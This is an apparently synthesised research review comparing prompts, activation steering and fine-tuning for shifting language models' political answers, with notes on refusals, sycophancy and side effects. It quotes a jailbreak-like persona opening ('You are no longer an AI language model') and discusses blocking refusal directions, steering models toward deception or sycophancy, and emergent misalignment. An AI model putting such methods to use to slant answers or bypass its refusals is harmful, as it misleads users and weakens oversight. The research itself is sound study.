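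It is hard to tell from the wording of a refusal why a model refused. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists ethics, safety guidelines and limits of knowledge as possible reasons, and treats censorship as a special kind of refusal aimed at politically sensitive content. A model could say "I can't answer that" for any of these reasons. Leading commercial models seem to resist less, since those that Bućan and colleagues tested nearly always took a side under the strongest personas.

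### Gemma moves, Llama refuses

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025, revised June 2026) gave Llama and Gemma the same 126 political questions, each with two possible answers. Each model answered as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, and in each role it saw no arguments, liberal arguments or conservative arguments, for a total of nine prompt conditions. Kabir scored each response as liberal, conservative or null (a refusal or any other failure to answer).

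Giving a model a political persona, such as a conservative one, changed its answers more than showing it arguments for that side. Gemma answered in both political roles, while Llama often gave no answer in the conservative one, especially on divisive social issues.

Kabir then steered both models with vectors derived from 874 other questions. One method used the difference between average activations, and the other selected SAE features based on how strongly and how often they were active. Both methods made Gemma steadily more conservative with few refusals, but in Llama they mainly increased refusals.

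To look for a reason, Kabir used SAEs to compare the features that were active in each model:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a liberal answer, over all layers and both steering directions | 80% to 96% | 45% to nearly 100% |
| Distinct features active on the 126 questions | 4,412 | 18,458 |
| Features selected as political | 16 | 71 |
| Average effect of a feature on the next token | 0.018 | 0.002 |
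| Largest effect of a feature on the next token | 0.25 | 0.88 |

On a typical question, Gemma had 7.3 times as many active features as Llama. Given short descriptions of the features, GPT-4o-mini rated Gemma's as more coherent. From the descriptions alone, it couldn't assign the question to any topic in 69% of cases for Llama and 39% for Gemma.

Kabir concludes that Gemma has more "ideological depth", meaning that it follows political instructions without failing and has a richer set of political features. On this account, Llama refuses because it has too few such features to follow the instructions. As a causal test, Kabir switched off the 71 selected features in Gemma. Gemma had almost never refused before, but its refusals then rose sharply on most topics.

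A model can have depth in this sense without having firm views, and may simply be easier to influence. When Kabir added arguments to the prompt, Gemma took more conservative positions than Llama but kept to them slightly less reliably. Both models were less consistent as conservatives than as liberals.

### What the feature counts leave open

The figure of 7.3 covers every feature that was active while the model read a political question, including some that would respond to grammar or the question format rather than to politics. Across all the questions, Gemma had only 4.2 times as many distinct features, so a typical Gemma feature must have fired on more of the questions than a typical Llama feature. Either broad political features or punctuation features would produce this pattern.

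The count also depends on how researchers built the SAE. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses about 50 active features per token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides several versions for each layer of Gemma, with different numbers of active features, so choosing a version that allows more raises the count without any change in Gemma. Kabir identifies the Gemma SAE by its layer and its size of 131,000 features, the same size as the Llama SAE, but these details don't determine how many features are active at once.

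Kabir read the instruct version of Llama with an SAE that He and colleagues had trained on the base version. If instruction training created or moved some of Llama's political features, this SAE could miss them. For Gemma, an SAE trained on the instruct model was available at the layer Kabir studied.

Tests of this problem are fairly reassuring. When He and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, prediction error rose by 0.162 in base Llama and by only 0.090 in the instruct model, though on different text. Lieberum and colleagues got similar results for Gemma. But prediction error on ordinary text would hardly change if an SAE missed a few political features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a narrower test, on Gemma's refusal direction. A chat-trained SAE reproduced that direction with a cosine similarity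 of 0.98, and a base-trained one with 0.86. So the mismatch probably makes the SAE miss something, though it seems unlikely to account for most of a sevenfold gap. It also can't explain Llama's refusals under the first steering method, which didn't use an SAE.

In the table, at least three quarters of the Gemma features that Kabir scored had almost no effect on the next token, and Llama's average effect was more than seven times higher. Gemma's flexibility may therefore depend on a few strong features rather than on having many.

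The ablation experiment is the best evidence for Kabir's account, but it lacks a control run that switches off 71 equally active features with no link to politics. Switching off any 71 highly active features might damage a model's ability to answer, and the null category includes both refusals and confused replies. Kabir acknowledges that in some of the new failures the model did not follow the instructions, although generic safety replies were more common. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used similar controls for steering vectors, comparing each one with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from shuffled labels. The real vectors did much better than either, as one would expect if their effect were specific.

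### Does Llama lack conservative knowledge?

Kabir's questions don't require much knowledge. The persona prompts restricted replies to A or B, so Llama only has to recognise which option a conservative would choose, not argue for it.

The pattern across topics also looks more like a rule against answering than missing knowledge. Llama refused most on divisive social issues, and its training text must contain a great deal of conservative opinion on those. A rule against offensive or sensitive content would lead to refusals on the same issues. But when Llama played a conservative and faced arguments, it gave mostly liberal answers on abortion and climate, whereas a simple rule against answering would have produced refusals.

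The wording of the persona prompts may have triggered some of the refusals. Both the liberal and conservative prompts began "You are no longer an AI language model", which resembles a common trick for getting around safety training. Because they shared this opening, it can't by itself explain why the conservative persona caused more trouble.

Other experiments suggest that Llama has learned a good deal about the conservative perspective. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the contrast between liberal and conservative personas inside Llama 3.1 8B with the contrast between their word models of liberal and conservative text, and the two correlated at 0.67. Between pairs of the eight models, the average correlation was 0.84. A model without a conservative perspective shouldn't reproduce the contrast that well.

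In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam asked the same instruct model which party the author of a tweet belonged to, and it was right 64.4% of the time. The separation between the parties in its activations would allow about 83% accuracy if the scores follow a normal distribution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the model was given no examples, but Llama still seems to contain more information about party than its answers show. Steering along the full partisan direction also reversed its stance on several issues, which would be hard if the model contained no conservative material.

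A model can also refuse political questions that it is able to answer. *Refusal Steering* (2025) added a refusal vector to an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which raised its refusal rate to as much as 72% on political prompts and increased it modestly on general ones. Fine-tuning can reduce refusals, as it did for the small Llama model in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, though that training could also have taught the model new positions.

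### The same multiplier is not the same dose

Llama's narrow range under steering may partly reflect a weaker push. Kabir compared the two models using the same multipliers, but a multiplier has no fixed meaning across models. Raj therefore expresses the dose as a fraction of the activation's usual length:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{r}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier, $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the steering vector, and $r$ is the average length of an activation at that layer. A vector of length 2 is a 20% push in a model whose activations have length 10, and a 2% push if their length is 100.

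The steering strength needed for a similar effect can differ widely between models. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a strength of 2 in Llama was the same fraction of the activation as a strength of 60 in a compressed Qwen model, and the two had similar effects. Kabir doesn't report this fraction. If it was smaller for Llama, Llama's answers would have moved less for that reason alone.

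Weak steering can't be the full explanation, because steering did produce refusals from Llama. Kabir's conservative vector may overlap with Llama's refusal direction, so that steering towards conservatism also steers towards refusal. The cosine between the two vectors would be easy to compute, and a high value would support the rule explanation.

### Llama before and after instruction training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam took up the third explanation by comparing the instruct model with base Llama 3.1 8B. Both models received 84 sentence openings on politics, history, science and everyday matters. Tam measured the partisan score of each model's activations at layer 18 and used an SAE to list the active features:

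| Measure over 84 openings | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.50 and 1.25 | −0.01 and 0.39 |
| Range | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Distinct features active | 706 | 244 |

The texts differed in the same way. The base model completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the organisation's own voice, while the instruct model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. On abortion, the base model called access "a right, not a privilege", and the instruct model set out arguments on each side.

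Tam also checked five hand-picked features with political themes, apparently the same five as in *The Amplifying Mirror*. In the instruct model, all five were at zero on every opening.

The steering test used two of these policy features, three features for writing style and the full partisan direction. Tam added each one at strengths from −6 to 6 on 12 openings. Without steering, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes were "not only a good idea, they are the law". When Tam turned up the feature for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called them "a joke". The instruct model described the programmes' aims in neutral terms whichever feature Tam turned up. Tam concludes that training left Llama's partisan structure intact but stopped it from affecting the text.

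This would also offer another explanation for Kabir's low feature count. The instruct model used 65% fewer distinct features than the base model on identical openings, so features that Kabir took to be missing from Llama may have been present but inactive. Counting the features active in base Llama on Kabir's questions would show how much of the gap to Gemma appeared during instruction training. Gemma is also an instruct model, so this explanation requires that its training suppressed fewer features.

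### Is the link cut or only weaker?

The policy features weren't very active in the base model either. One fired on the opening about the Heritage Foundation. Another fired on six openings, three of which were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. The drop from occasional activity to none is smaller than "fell silent" suggests. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, these features also responded strongly when the instruct model was given partisan tweets, so it can still use them when the text is partisan enough.

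The size of the drop in range depends partly on one opening, about the Heritage Foundation, which gave the base model its highest score. The standard deviation is less sensitive to a single extreme case, and it fell by a factor of 3.4. Tam trained the probe on the instruct model and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Even after the range shrank, the instruct model's scores spanned more than twice the gap between the average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets.

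Prompt format could explain part of the change. The instruct model's replies in *The Neutral Mask* read like a chat assistant's, while in *The Amplifying Mirror* the same model continued the sentences. Neither study states the format, but a chat format places the same few tokens after every user message. If Tam took the instruct model's activations at the last of these tokens, the activations would resemble one another whatever the topic. That would narrow the scores and reduce the number of distinct features even if training had not changed the model's politics.

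The steered texts don't show a complete break either, because steering still had some effect. With the progressive feature turned up, the instruct model's description of diversity programmes mentioned "historical and systemic barriers", which Tam describes as a subtle change of framing.

Instruction training may instead have made the balanced opening so likely that a moderate push can't displace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model is equally likely to begin with a left-wing or a right-wing opening. A push that adds 2 to the log-odds of the right-wing opening raises its probability from 50% to 88%. If the instruct model gives a right-wing opening a probability of 0.1% and a balanced one the other 99.9%, the same push raises the right-wing opening only to 0.7%, and a reader would see no change. A push four times as strong would raise it to 75%. The two models in this example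 differ only in their starting odds, and the link between feature and text is equally strong in both.

### Comparing Tam's two doses

If a higher threshold is the explanation, the push in *The Amplifying Mirror* should have been stronger than the one in *The Neutral Mask*, but the two studies report its strength in different units. *The Amplifying Mirror* pushed along the full direction by 15–30% of the activation's length, while *The Neutral Mask* added a vector with a fixed length of 3 or 6.

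The figures in *Rule vs. Consequence* imply an average activation length of about 14 in the Llama model it steered. If that also holds at Tam's layer, the earlier pushes were roughly 2 to 4 long, so the later ones were at least as long.

In *The Neutral Mask*, a push of 6 along the full direction changed the partisan score by 12 points, while pushing the strongest policy feature changed it by 1.46 points. Most of the single-feature push went in other directions. By the same conversion, the earlier experiment changed the score by about 4 to 8 points, three to six times as much as any single policy feature did, so the two results can both be right.

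This is less certain because *The Amplifying Mirror* also describes its push as proportional to the activation's existing partisan reading, which would make it far smaller. A change of 1.46 points is also large compared with the 0.17 points between the average Republican and Democratic tweets. On the other hand, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steered single features for style and emotion in an instruct version of Llama at strengths of 8 to 14, all above Tam's maximum, so a strength of 6 may have been too low for a single feature to have much visible effect on the text.

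### An experiment that would decide

The most useful experiment would run base and instruct Llama on the same text in the same format, with pushes matched by how much they change the partisan score. A single feature can't match the full direction's 12-point change, because that would take a push of length 49, several times the length of the activation itself. But the full direction can be reduced to a strength of 0.73, where it changes the score by 1.46 points, the same as the policy feature. If the instruct model stays balanced at 0.73 but becomes partisan at 3 or 6, training has raised the strength needed to make it partisan. If it stays balanced at every strength while the base model becomes partisan, Tam's stronger claim holds.

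Tam has already done part of this, because the steering test included the full direction as a control and so produced 48 steered texts from the instruct model. Tam reports only their score changes, which are identical for both models because they follow from the arithmetic of adding a vector. Publishing the texts would show whether the full direction still works when the model answers as a chat assistant.

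To bring in the other two explanations, a researcher would also have to block refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct refusal directions in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but changing any of them had nearly the same effect on whether the model refused. Blocking one should therefore remove most of Llama's refusals, whatever caused them, and the informative part is what Llama answers instead. The explanations predict different results:

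| Test | Rule against answering | Missing features | Severed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama continues a conservative essay | Competent argument | Vague or generic text | Competent argument |
| Instruct Llama plays a conservative with refusals blocked | Conservative answers | Inconsistent answers | Balanced or hedged answers |
| Instruct Llama receives a strong push along the full direction | Refusals | Little change, then incoherent text | Balanced text |

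*The Amplifying Mirror* ran a test similar to the last one, and the model produced partisan text, which matches none of the three predictions. This result favours a raised threshold as the explanation, at least when the model is continuing a sentence rather than answering a user.

Activations could provide a separate check on refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared questions that models refuse because they can't know the answer with questions they refuse on safety grounds. They used 213 matched sets of prompts in versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two kinds of refusal had similar directions, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79, but differed in the later layers, where knowledge refusals were closer to representations of uncertainty and safety refusals were closer to representations of safety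 and policy.

Llama's refusals to play a conservative could be compared with both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. If they resembled safety refusals, that would cast serious doubt on Kabir's account. A resemblance to knowledge refusals would support it, though less firmly, because Son and colleagues asked about things like fictional people, and a model that knows little about conservative views might not represent itself as uncertain.

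## What else changes: accuracy, fluency and other behaviour

A method that moves a model's political answers can also make the model less fluent, worse at following instructions or more likely to flatter users. In direct comparisons on small open models, a well-written prompt usually has the fewest side effects, simple steering vectors do the most damage relative to their effect, and fine-tuning falls in between. Newer steering methods can have a stronger effect than a prompt, but with more side effects.

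Most of this evidence comes from steering models towards topics, personality traits and styles. Only two of the studies below measured anything political. One trained models on the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans, and the other steered a model's emotions and recorded its political answers. Neither compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering when each had shifted a model equally far on a political scale, so the overall ranking of the three methods is based on studies of other behaviours.

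### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

In the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods on the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tried to make the models work a given concept, such as a landmark, into their answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts. For methods that needed training data, they used 72 pairs of responses per concept, where one response in each pair included the concept and the other did not.

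GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the concept. The researchers also measured eleven possible side effects. Two concerned the text itself: its fluency and its relevance to the request. Four concerned ability: general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions. The other five were compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, preference for true over false answers, and two measures of social bias. The composite side effect is the average loss across all eleven:

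$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{before}} - x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$, arranged so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the length of its scale. If fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on its two-point scale, it contributes a loss of 0.1 to the average.

No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a tailored prompt without a larger composite loss, in either model. The best method raised concept expression in the 9B model by 1.30 points, with a composite loss of 0.12. The prompt didn't reach that level of expression, so prompting isn't better in every respect.

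The result hardly depends on counting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one ability might therefore find a better method than prompting.

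The next table comes from another part of the study, which used English requests and 50 concepts (13 to 15 for supervised fine-tuning without LoRA). All figures are changes on two-point scales, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
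| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning without LoRA | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Steering with an SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

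The two prompts differ from each other as much as some of the methods do. For the tailored prompt, a language model wrote a separate instruction for each concept. The fixed prompt told the model to bring in the concept "even if it is not related to the question". In the 9B model, the fixed prompt produced the largest concept gain in the table and one of the largest losses of relevance. A political persona that tells a model never to depart from its ideology might have a similar effect on non-political questions.

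The training data probably explains part of the fine-tuned models' loss of relevance. They learned from example responses by a model that was instructed to include the concept even if the result wasn't fully coherent. The study also tested only one training setup for each kind of fine-tuning, and a shorter run might have done less damage.

These losses may be smaller for political shifts, because a conservative slant doesn't take an answer about tax off the subject the way mentioning a landmark does. The comparable failure is politics turning up in answers to unrelated questions. For example, Tam's steered Llama recommended different cities to live in depending on the direction of the steering.

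Side effects tended to grow when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. In the 9B model, the relevance loss rose from 0.19 to 0.51 with LoRA, from 0.38 to 0.67 with the difference of averages, and only from 0.04 to 0.08 with the tailored prompt. The concept gains from all three methods persisted. This fits the political steering results from Gurgurov and colleagues, whose English vectors still worked in Turkish and Romanian but left many answers unusable.

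### Steering that imitates a prompt

The strongest steering method in the table comes from *Steer Like the LLM*, by Heyman and Vandeputte (2026). They compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without a steering prompt. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, which is applied with equal strength at every token, the prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and places where the reply could have gone either way, and barely at all at others.

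Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength of the push depend on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ h\cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $z$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. Training sets $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those the prompt would have produced. If $h\cdot w + b$ is negative, that token is not steered. The best version applies this method at every layer.

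One of their tests steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The researchers adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as prompted ones, then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Prompt | Steering that imitates a prompt | Difference of averages, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 28.9 |
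| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 34.8 |

The new method clearly beat the prompt on Qwen and beat it by about a point on the two Llama models. The simple vector did much worse on all three.

Heyman and Vandeputte also used the benchmark that set the terms for this debate, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). It gives each answer from 0 to 2 points for concept expression ($C$), relevance ($R$) and fluency ($F$), then combines them with a harmonic mean:

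$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. In the original results, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. For Gemma 2 9B at the layer Heyman and Vandeputte used, prompting scored 1.08, LoRA 0.60, a difference of averages 0.32 and SAE features 0.19. Steering that imitates a prompt reached 1.12. On the 2B model, it scored 0.87 and prompting scored 0.73, but its answers were noticeably less relevant.

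This result mostly agrees with the October study. Yang and colleagues also found that this method beats prompting on the *AxBench* score, but it loses its advantage when the comparison includes all eleven side effects, because the score covers only two of them. A steered model can get worse at mathematics or start to comply with harmful requests without losing points on *AxBench*.

Steering was less reliable for formatting instructions, such as writing in JSON or avoiding commas. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting achieved 86% compliance and the best steering method 72%, although steering did slightly better than prompting on two of the other three models. Some instructions also specified a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction can't express. A detailed political programme with a separate position on each issue may be hard to express in one direction for the same reason.

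Developers can also combine prompting and steering. Adding a single-layer version of the new steering method to the prompt raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B, the same combination raised compliance from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell from 82 to 76 out of 100.

### Why a simple vector can look as good as a prompt

An earlier study, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), reported more favourable results for simple vectors. It compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering method used a difference of averages at one layer, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. The study describes fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it.

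| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works well for dispositions and badly for identities that depend on knowledge. A vector can make a model sound more anxious, but it can't supply the details of Marie Curie's life. A political position involves both. Hostility to regulation is partly a disposition, while representing a particular party takes knowledge of its programme. The vegan advocate is probably the closest of the 50 to a political persona, and it belongs to a group for which prompting worked much better than steering.

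The second row is hard to reconcile with Heyman and Vandeputte's result for the same model. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B towards sycophancy and making things up, but their simple vector scored 30, against 96 for the prompt. One reason is that a vector can express a trait more strongly if the replies are allowed to become less coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte required steered replies to be at least as coherent as prompted ones, while Bas and Novak's steered replies averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Relevance in Bas and Novak's steered replies also fell to 44, against 79 and 82 for their two prompted models. When Heyman and Vandeputte accepted a coherence of 80, their simple vector's score on this model rose from 30 to 50.

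The studies also used different prompts. Bas and Novak used one line, "You are" followed by a description. Heyman and Vandeputte used five instructions per trait, written to elicit that trait, so they compared steering with stronger prompting.

Bas and Novak's averages for coherence and relevance may also exaggerate the damage, because they include steering strengths that no sensible developer would use in a released model. They tested strengths from 1 to 20, and quality fell steadily as strength rose, while the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths.

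The choice of vector and strength explains other differences too. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut the poor SAE results in *AxBench*. They matched each feature in Gemma 2 9B to tags people had put on posts in online forums, one of them about politics, instead of relying on a language model's descriptions of the features. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one for all. SAE steering then came close to the *AxBench* result for LoRA, though it still trailed prompting.

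Part of that improvement comes from selection. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only features that matched a tag closely and had passed a test related to steering ability, whereas *AxBench* started from a random sample of concepts. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a developer who needs a feature for one particular political position will find a good one.

The judging also adds some uncertainty. Wu and colleagues had five people rate steered answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the language model judge's. The automatic judge was about as reliable as a person, but people didn't agree very closely, so small differences between methods mean little.

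These comparisons suggest that steering may be able to do more than existing political experiments show. Kim, Tam and Gurgurov all used probe directions or differences of averages, and in the October study both methods were much weaker than interventions trained to produce the desired text. It is still unknown whether a trained political intervention would cause fewer invented quotations than Tam's did, or keep the model coherent at higher strengths than Kim's did.

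### One vector, many behaviours

A developer can't tell from a composite score which behaviours will change. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured changes in individual behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). They listed 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty, and found vectors that reliably changed 47 to 52 of them in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They then steered each behaviour that had a reliable vector at five strengths. Another model scored every reply, about 128,000 per steered model, on all 67 behaviours.

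Steering one behaviour reliably changed between a third and a half of the others, or 22 to 33 behaviours. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviours changed too.

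None of the 67 behaviours was political, but this pattern could matter for political vectors, since the partisan score in *The Neutral Mask* partly reflected formal, numbered writing. If steering a model to the right also changes the length or structure of its replies, it could alter a group of other behaviours too.

The study also found that steering one trait often affects a second trait differently from how steering the second affects the first. Of the pairs with a reliable effect in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. This undermines the popular practice of predicting side effects from the cosine between two steering vectors, because the cosine is the same in both directions.

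The layers after the intervention can produce this asymmetry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the political direction is $u = (1, 0)$ and the formality direction is $w = (0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0, so the simple method predicts no side effects. Now suppose that the later layers transform every push by the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A political push of size 1 becomes $Wu = (1, -0.5)$, which makes the text less formal. A push towards formality becomes $Ww = (0.5, 1)$, which moves the text to the right. The two directions were orthogonal where the researcher added them, but each vector still affects the other behaviour, with opposite signs.

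In the real measurements, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives explained 23%. Similarity to a model's refusal direction didn't predict the effect on refusals either. Ong and colleagues cite earlier work in which personality vectors still interfered with each other after researchers made them perpendicular.

This weakens several geometric arguments about political steering. Hu and colleagues found little overlap between the vectors for economic equality and state authority in a late layer, but steering the model on economics there may still change its answers about authority. Subtracting a known unwanted direction from a vector also doesn't guarantee that the unwanted change will disappear, since later layers can bring it back.

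Ong and colleagues did find a better forecast. They estimated a matrix like $W$ from one to two thousand ordinary replies, without steering the model, and trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour in a later layer. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Among the 10% of side effects that this method predicted would be largest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. Some behaviours change more than others whatever the researcher steers, and knowing which ones do was a better guide to size. A developer could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests.

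Side effects can also include harmful behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found that steering a model towards one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated requests. The paper didn't test political vectors.

### Party training and personal advice

The best evidence on side effects of political training comes from *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, by Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (August 2026). They adapted four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 groups of Americans, including Democrats and Republicans. The training data consisted of survey questions rewritten as chat messages, with replies arguing for each option. For DPO, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one. Supervised training used only the preferred replies. Each party's training set contained 28,170 pairs,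 drawn from the same 939 questions. A third version had no training and used a one-line persona in the system prompt instead.

To test for flattery, the researchers used 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had decided the poster was in the wrong. They removed posts that gave clear hints about the poster's politics or other group membership. Another model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each reply affirmed the poster.

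After DPO, the Democratic models affirmed the people who wrote the posts more than the original models did, and the Republican models affirmed them less, by similar amounts. The decrease appeared in all four Republican models, and the increase in three of the four Democratic ones. Neither the posts nor the prompts mentioned a party, so the change must have come from the training.

The Democratic models affirmed the author more, but they weren't more submissive in general. They were less inclined to accept the author's account of the conflict. When a user challenged a correct factual answer with "Are you sure?", they switched to a wrong answer less often than the originals did, in all four cases. The Republican models did not become more resistant to this challenge.

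Zhao and colleagues doubt that a single tendency to agree with people can explain this pattern. For the posts where the two parties' models differed most, they looked for the most similar training example and found the same survey question in both datasets, with opposite preferred answers. Each model argued its own party's side. A model trained on one party's view of family obligations will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it is no more eager to please. On that reading, some of the apparent flattery comes from political views that the model also applies to personal advice.

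DPO matched the groups' answers more often than supervised training did, but changed the style of the advice less. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models chose a given group's answer 29% of the time, averaged over all the groups. The one-line persona raised this to 30%, supervised training to 38% and DPO to 41%. Supervised training made the replies blunter in all 52 combinations of model and group, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while DPO left bluntness almost unchanged.

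Zhao and colleagues point out that DPO, unlike supervised training, keeps the model close to its original version. The training data may be a second reason for the difference. All the replies argued for one option without hedging, so supervised training taught the models not to hedge. In the DPO pairs, both the preferred and the rejected reply were unhedged. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two, so training on them provided little signal to change the models' style. A developer who wants to shift only a model's political positions would therefore do well to write rejected answers that differ from the preferred ones only in position.

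The persona prompt barely improved the match with the group's opinions but still changed the sycophancy scores. However, it was only one line long, which makes it a weak prompt compared with the long personas that Bućan and colleagues used. The study also trained each model only once per group, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

An overall sycophancy score would hide many of these changes. On average, the individual measures moved twice as far as their combined score, because increases on some cancelled decreases on others. The composite score in the October study has the same weakness, since a gain in knowledge can offset a loss in fluency. Similarly, GPT-4.1's unchanged mathematics score after training on economics is weak evidence of how the training affected its advice or honesty.

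### Emotions and a voting questionnaire

A developer can also shift political answers by accident while steering something else. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026 workshop paper), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models with vectors for different emotions and gave them the Wahl-O-Mat, the German voter questionnaire. In Mistral 7B, vectors for positive emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right.

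The ranking of parties stayed the same under all 84 steering conditions. If the ranking is calculated from the answers, as it is on the Wahl-O-Mat website, it can stay the same even when some answers change. Suppose a model agrees with the Greens on 28 of 38 statements and with the conservative CDU-CSU on 18. Switching three answers from the Greens' position to the CDU-CSU's changes the totals to 25 and 21, and the Greens still come first. An audit that reported only the closest party would miss this shift.

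If a cheerful model gives more left-wing answers, this could be partly because it agrees with more statements of any kind. That would move its answers to the left if agreeing is more often the left-wing answer on the questionnaire. Repeating the test with every statement reversed would separate this effect from a change in political attitudes.

Another vector, which shifted Mistral's moral reasoning between following rules and weighing consequences, changed its answers to moral dilemmas but not its results on either of the two political tests. Side effects are hard to predict here too, since moral reasoning might seem closer to politics than mood is.

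Qwen 2.5 7B's answers stayed the same on 89% of the statements, and Gemma 2 9B's on 95%. Emotions may not affect these models' political attitudes, or the shifts may have been too small to change a fixed-choice answer. Comparing the probabilities the models gave to each option would show which explanation is right.

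## How long a shift lasts

A political shift made with a prompt or a steering vector lasts only while the operator keeps applying it, and it can fade within a single conversation. A shift made by fine-tuning stays in the weights until someone trains the model again, but experiments on other behaviours suggest that training on a little opposing data can undo it quickly.

A developer who has made a chatbot economically right-wing would want to test whether the shift lasts when someone deletes the system prompt or switches off the steering vector, when a conversation runs to thirty turns, when a user argues for the other side or tells the model to take that side, and when someone later trains the model for another purpose.

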